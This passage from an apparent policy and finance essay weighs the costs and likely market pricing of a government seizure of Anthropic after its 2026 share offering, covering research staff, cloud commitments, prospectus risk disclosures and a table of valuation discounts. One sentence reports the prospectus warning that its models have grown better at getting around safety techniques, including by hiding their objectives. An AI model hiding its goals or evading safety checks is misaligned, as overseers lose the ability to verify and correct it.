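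Researchers may become less important. Nolan reports that Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research". In the November amendment it added that it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If models can do most of the work, a government that seizes them also gains much of the lab's research capacity, and the staff's freedom to leave protects the company less. That would remove one of officials' main reasons to hold back.

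Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. A government that lost the people who study this would also be depending on models it could not check.

Cloud companies own most of the machines that Anthropic uses, so a seizure would give the government contracts for computing rather than the machines themselves. About $213.8 billion of the commitments, nearly a quarter, either come with a right to cancel or depend on conditions not yet met. Some of those arrangements might end after a change of control, which would save money but leave the government with less computing for the next model. Officials could try to compel the cloud companies to keep serving the lab, but they would then be coercing some of the country's largest companies as well.

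If the researchers, cloud capacity and outside funding were all lost, the government would still have the current models, the code, the training data and any remaining cash. The owners would have lost a lab worth $1.5 trillion, while the government would have gained perhaps the cash and a year's use of good software.

### How investors could price the risk

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic warned investors about a seizure. Fortune's Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the prospectus. Porcaro, who quotes the amended prospectus, thinks it may omit the danger that the government could take control cheaply. Both could be right, because a prospectus could mention nationalization without disclosing that control depends on two shares. Most of the specific dangers reported in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026)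 involve coercion short of seizure, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in contracts and visa decisions, and the return of export controls.

Anthropic's risk section is so long that a mention of nationalization would reveal little about how likely the company thinks it is. The section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). A warning could matter more in court, where the government would cite it as evidence that shareholders knew the risk when they bought, as it could with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

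An investor can roughly price the risk of seizure. If a share will earn its owner $1 next year and its earnings will grow 7% a year after that, an investor who wants a 10% return would value it at $1 divided by 0.03, or about $33. A risk of seizure raises the return the investor needs by the yearly chance of seizure multiplied by the fraction of the investment that a seizure would destroy. The table shows how much this lowers the share price.

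| Yearly chance of seizure | Seizure destroys everything | Seizure destroys half | Seizure destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −25% | −14% | −3% |
| 3% | −50% | −33% | −9% |

Even a small risk of seizure has a large effect on a growing company's value, because the risk recurs every year and most of the value comes from profits many years away. A 1% yearly chance of losing half its value lowers the price of a $1.5 trillion company by about $210 billion. The amount owners expect to recover matters as much as the odds of seizure. A 3% chance of a seizure that pays owners 90% of their money lowers the price less than a 1% chance of one that pays them half.

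Two things would push the discount higher. A seizure would most likely come in a war or other emergency, when investors' other holdings would be falling too, so they would want a higher return for bearing the risk. They also can't easily insure against it, because the expropriation cover that the World Bank's insurance arm and private insurers sell to companies investing abroad generally doesn't protect investors from their own government.

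Investors did not seem to worry much about seizure in November. They paid more than Anthropic had asked, a week after Porcaro published his argument. The doubts that investors voiced to Newsweek were about price, competition and market size (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). When the shares fell after the first day, Dina attributed the fall to a worldwide sell-off, trouble at Nvidia, Apple's plans for its own AI agent and the chance that Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would make data centers harder to build.

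Earlier prices suggest the same thing. A proxy for Anthropic's value fell 3.7% after the June order, and according to Mowshowitz, prediction markets marked the company down about 4% in October on news of slower growth. Traders reacted about as strongly to an order that took its best models offline as they did to slower growth.

Anthropic now has listed shares, so economists can run an event study the next time it clashes with the government, but they will be able to detect only a large effect. In its first two weeks the stock moved by 5% or 10% in a day for reasons unrelated to Washington, so a government order could cost the owners $100 billion without causing a price drop that economists could clearly attribute to it.
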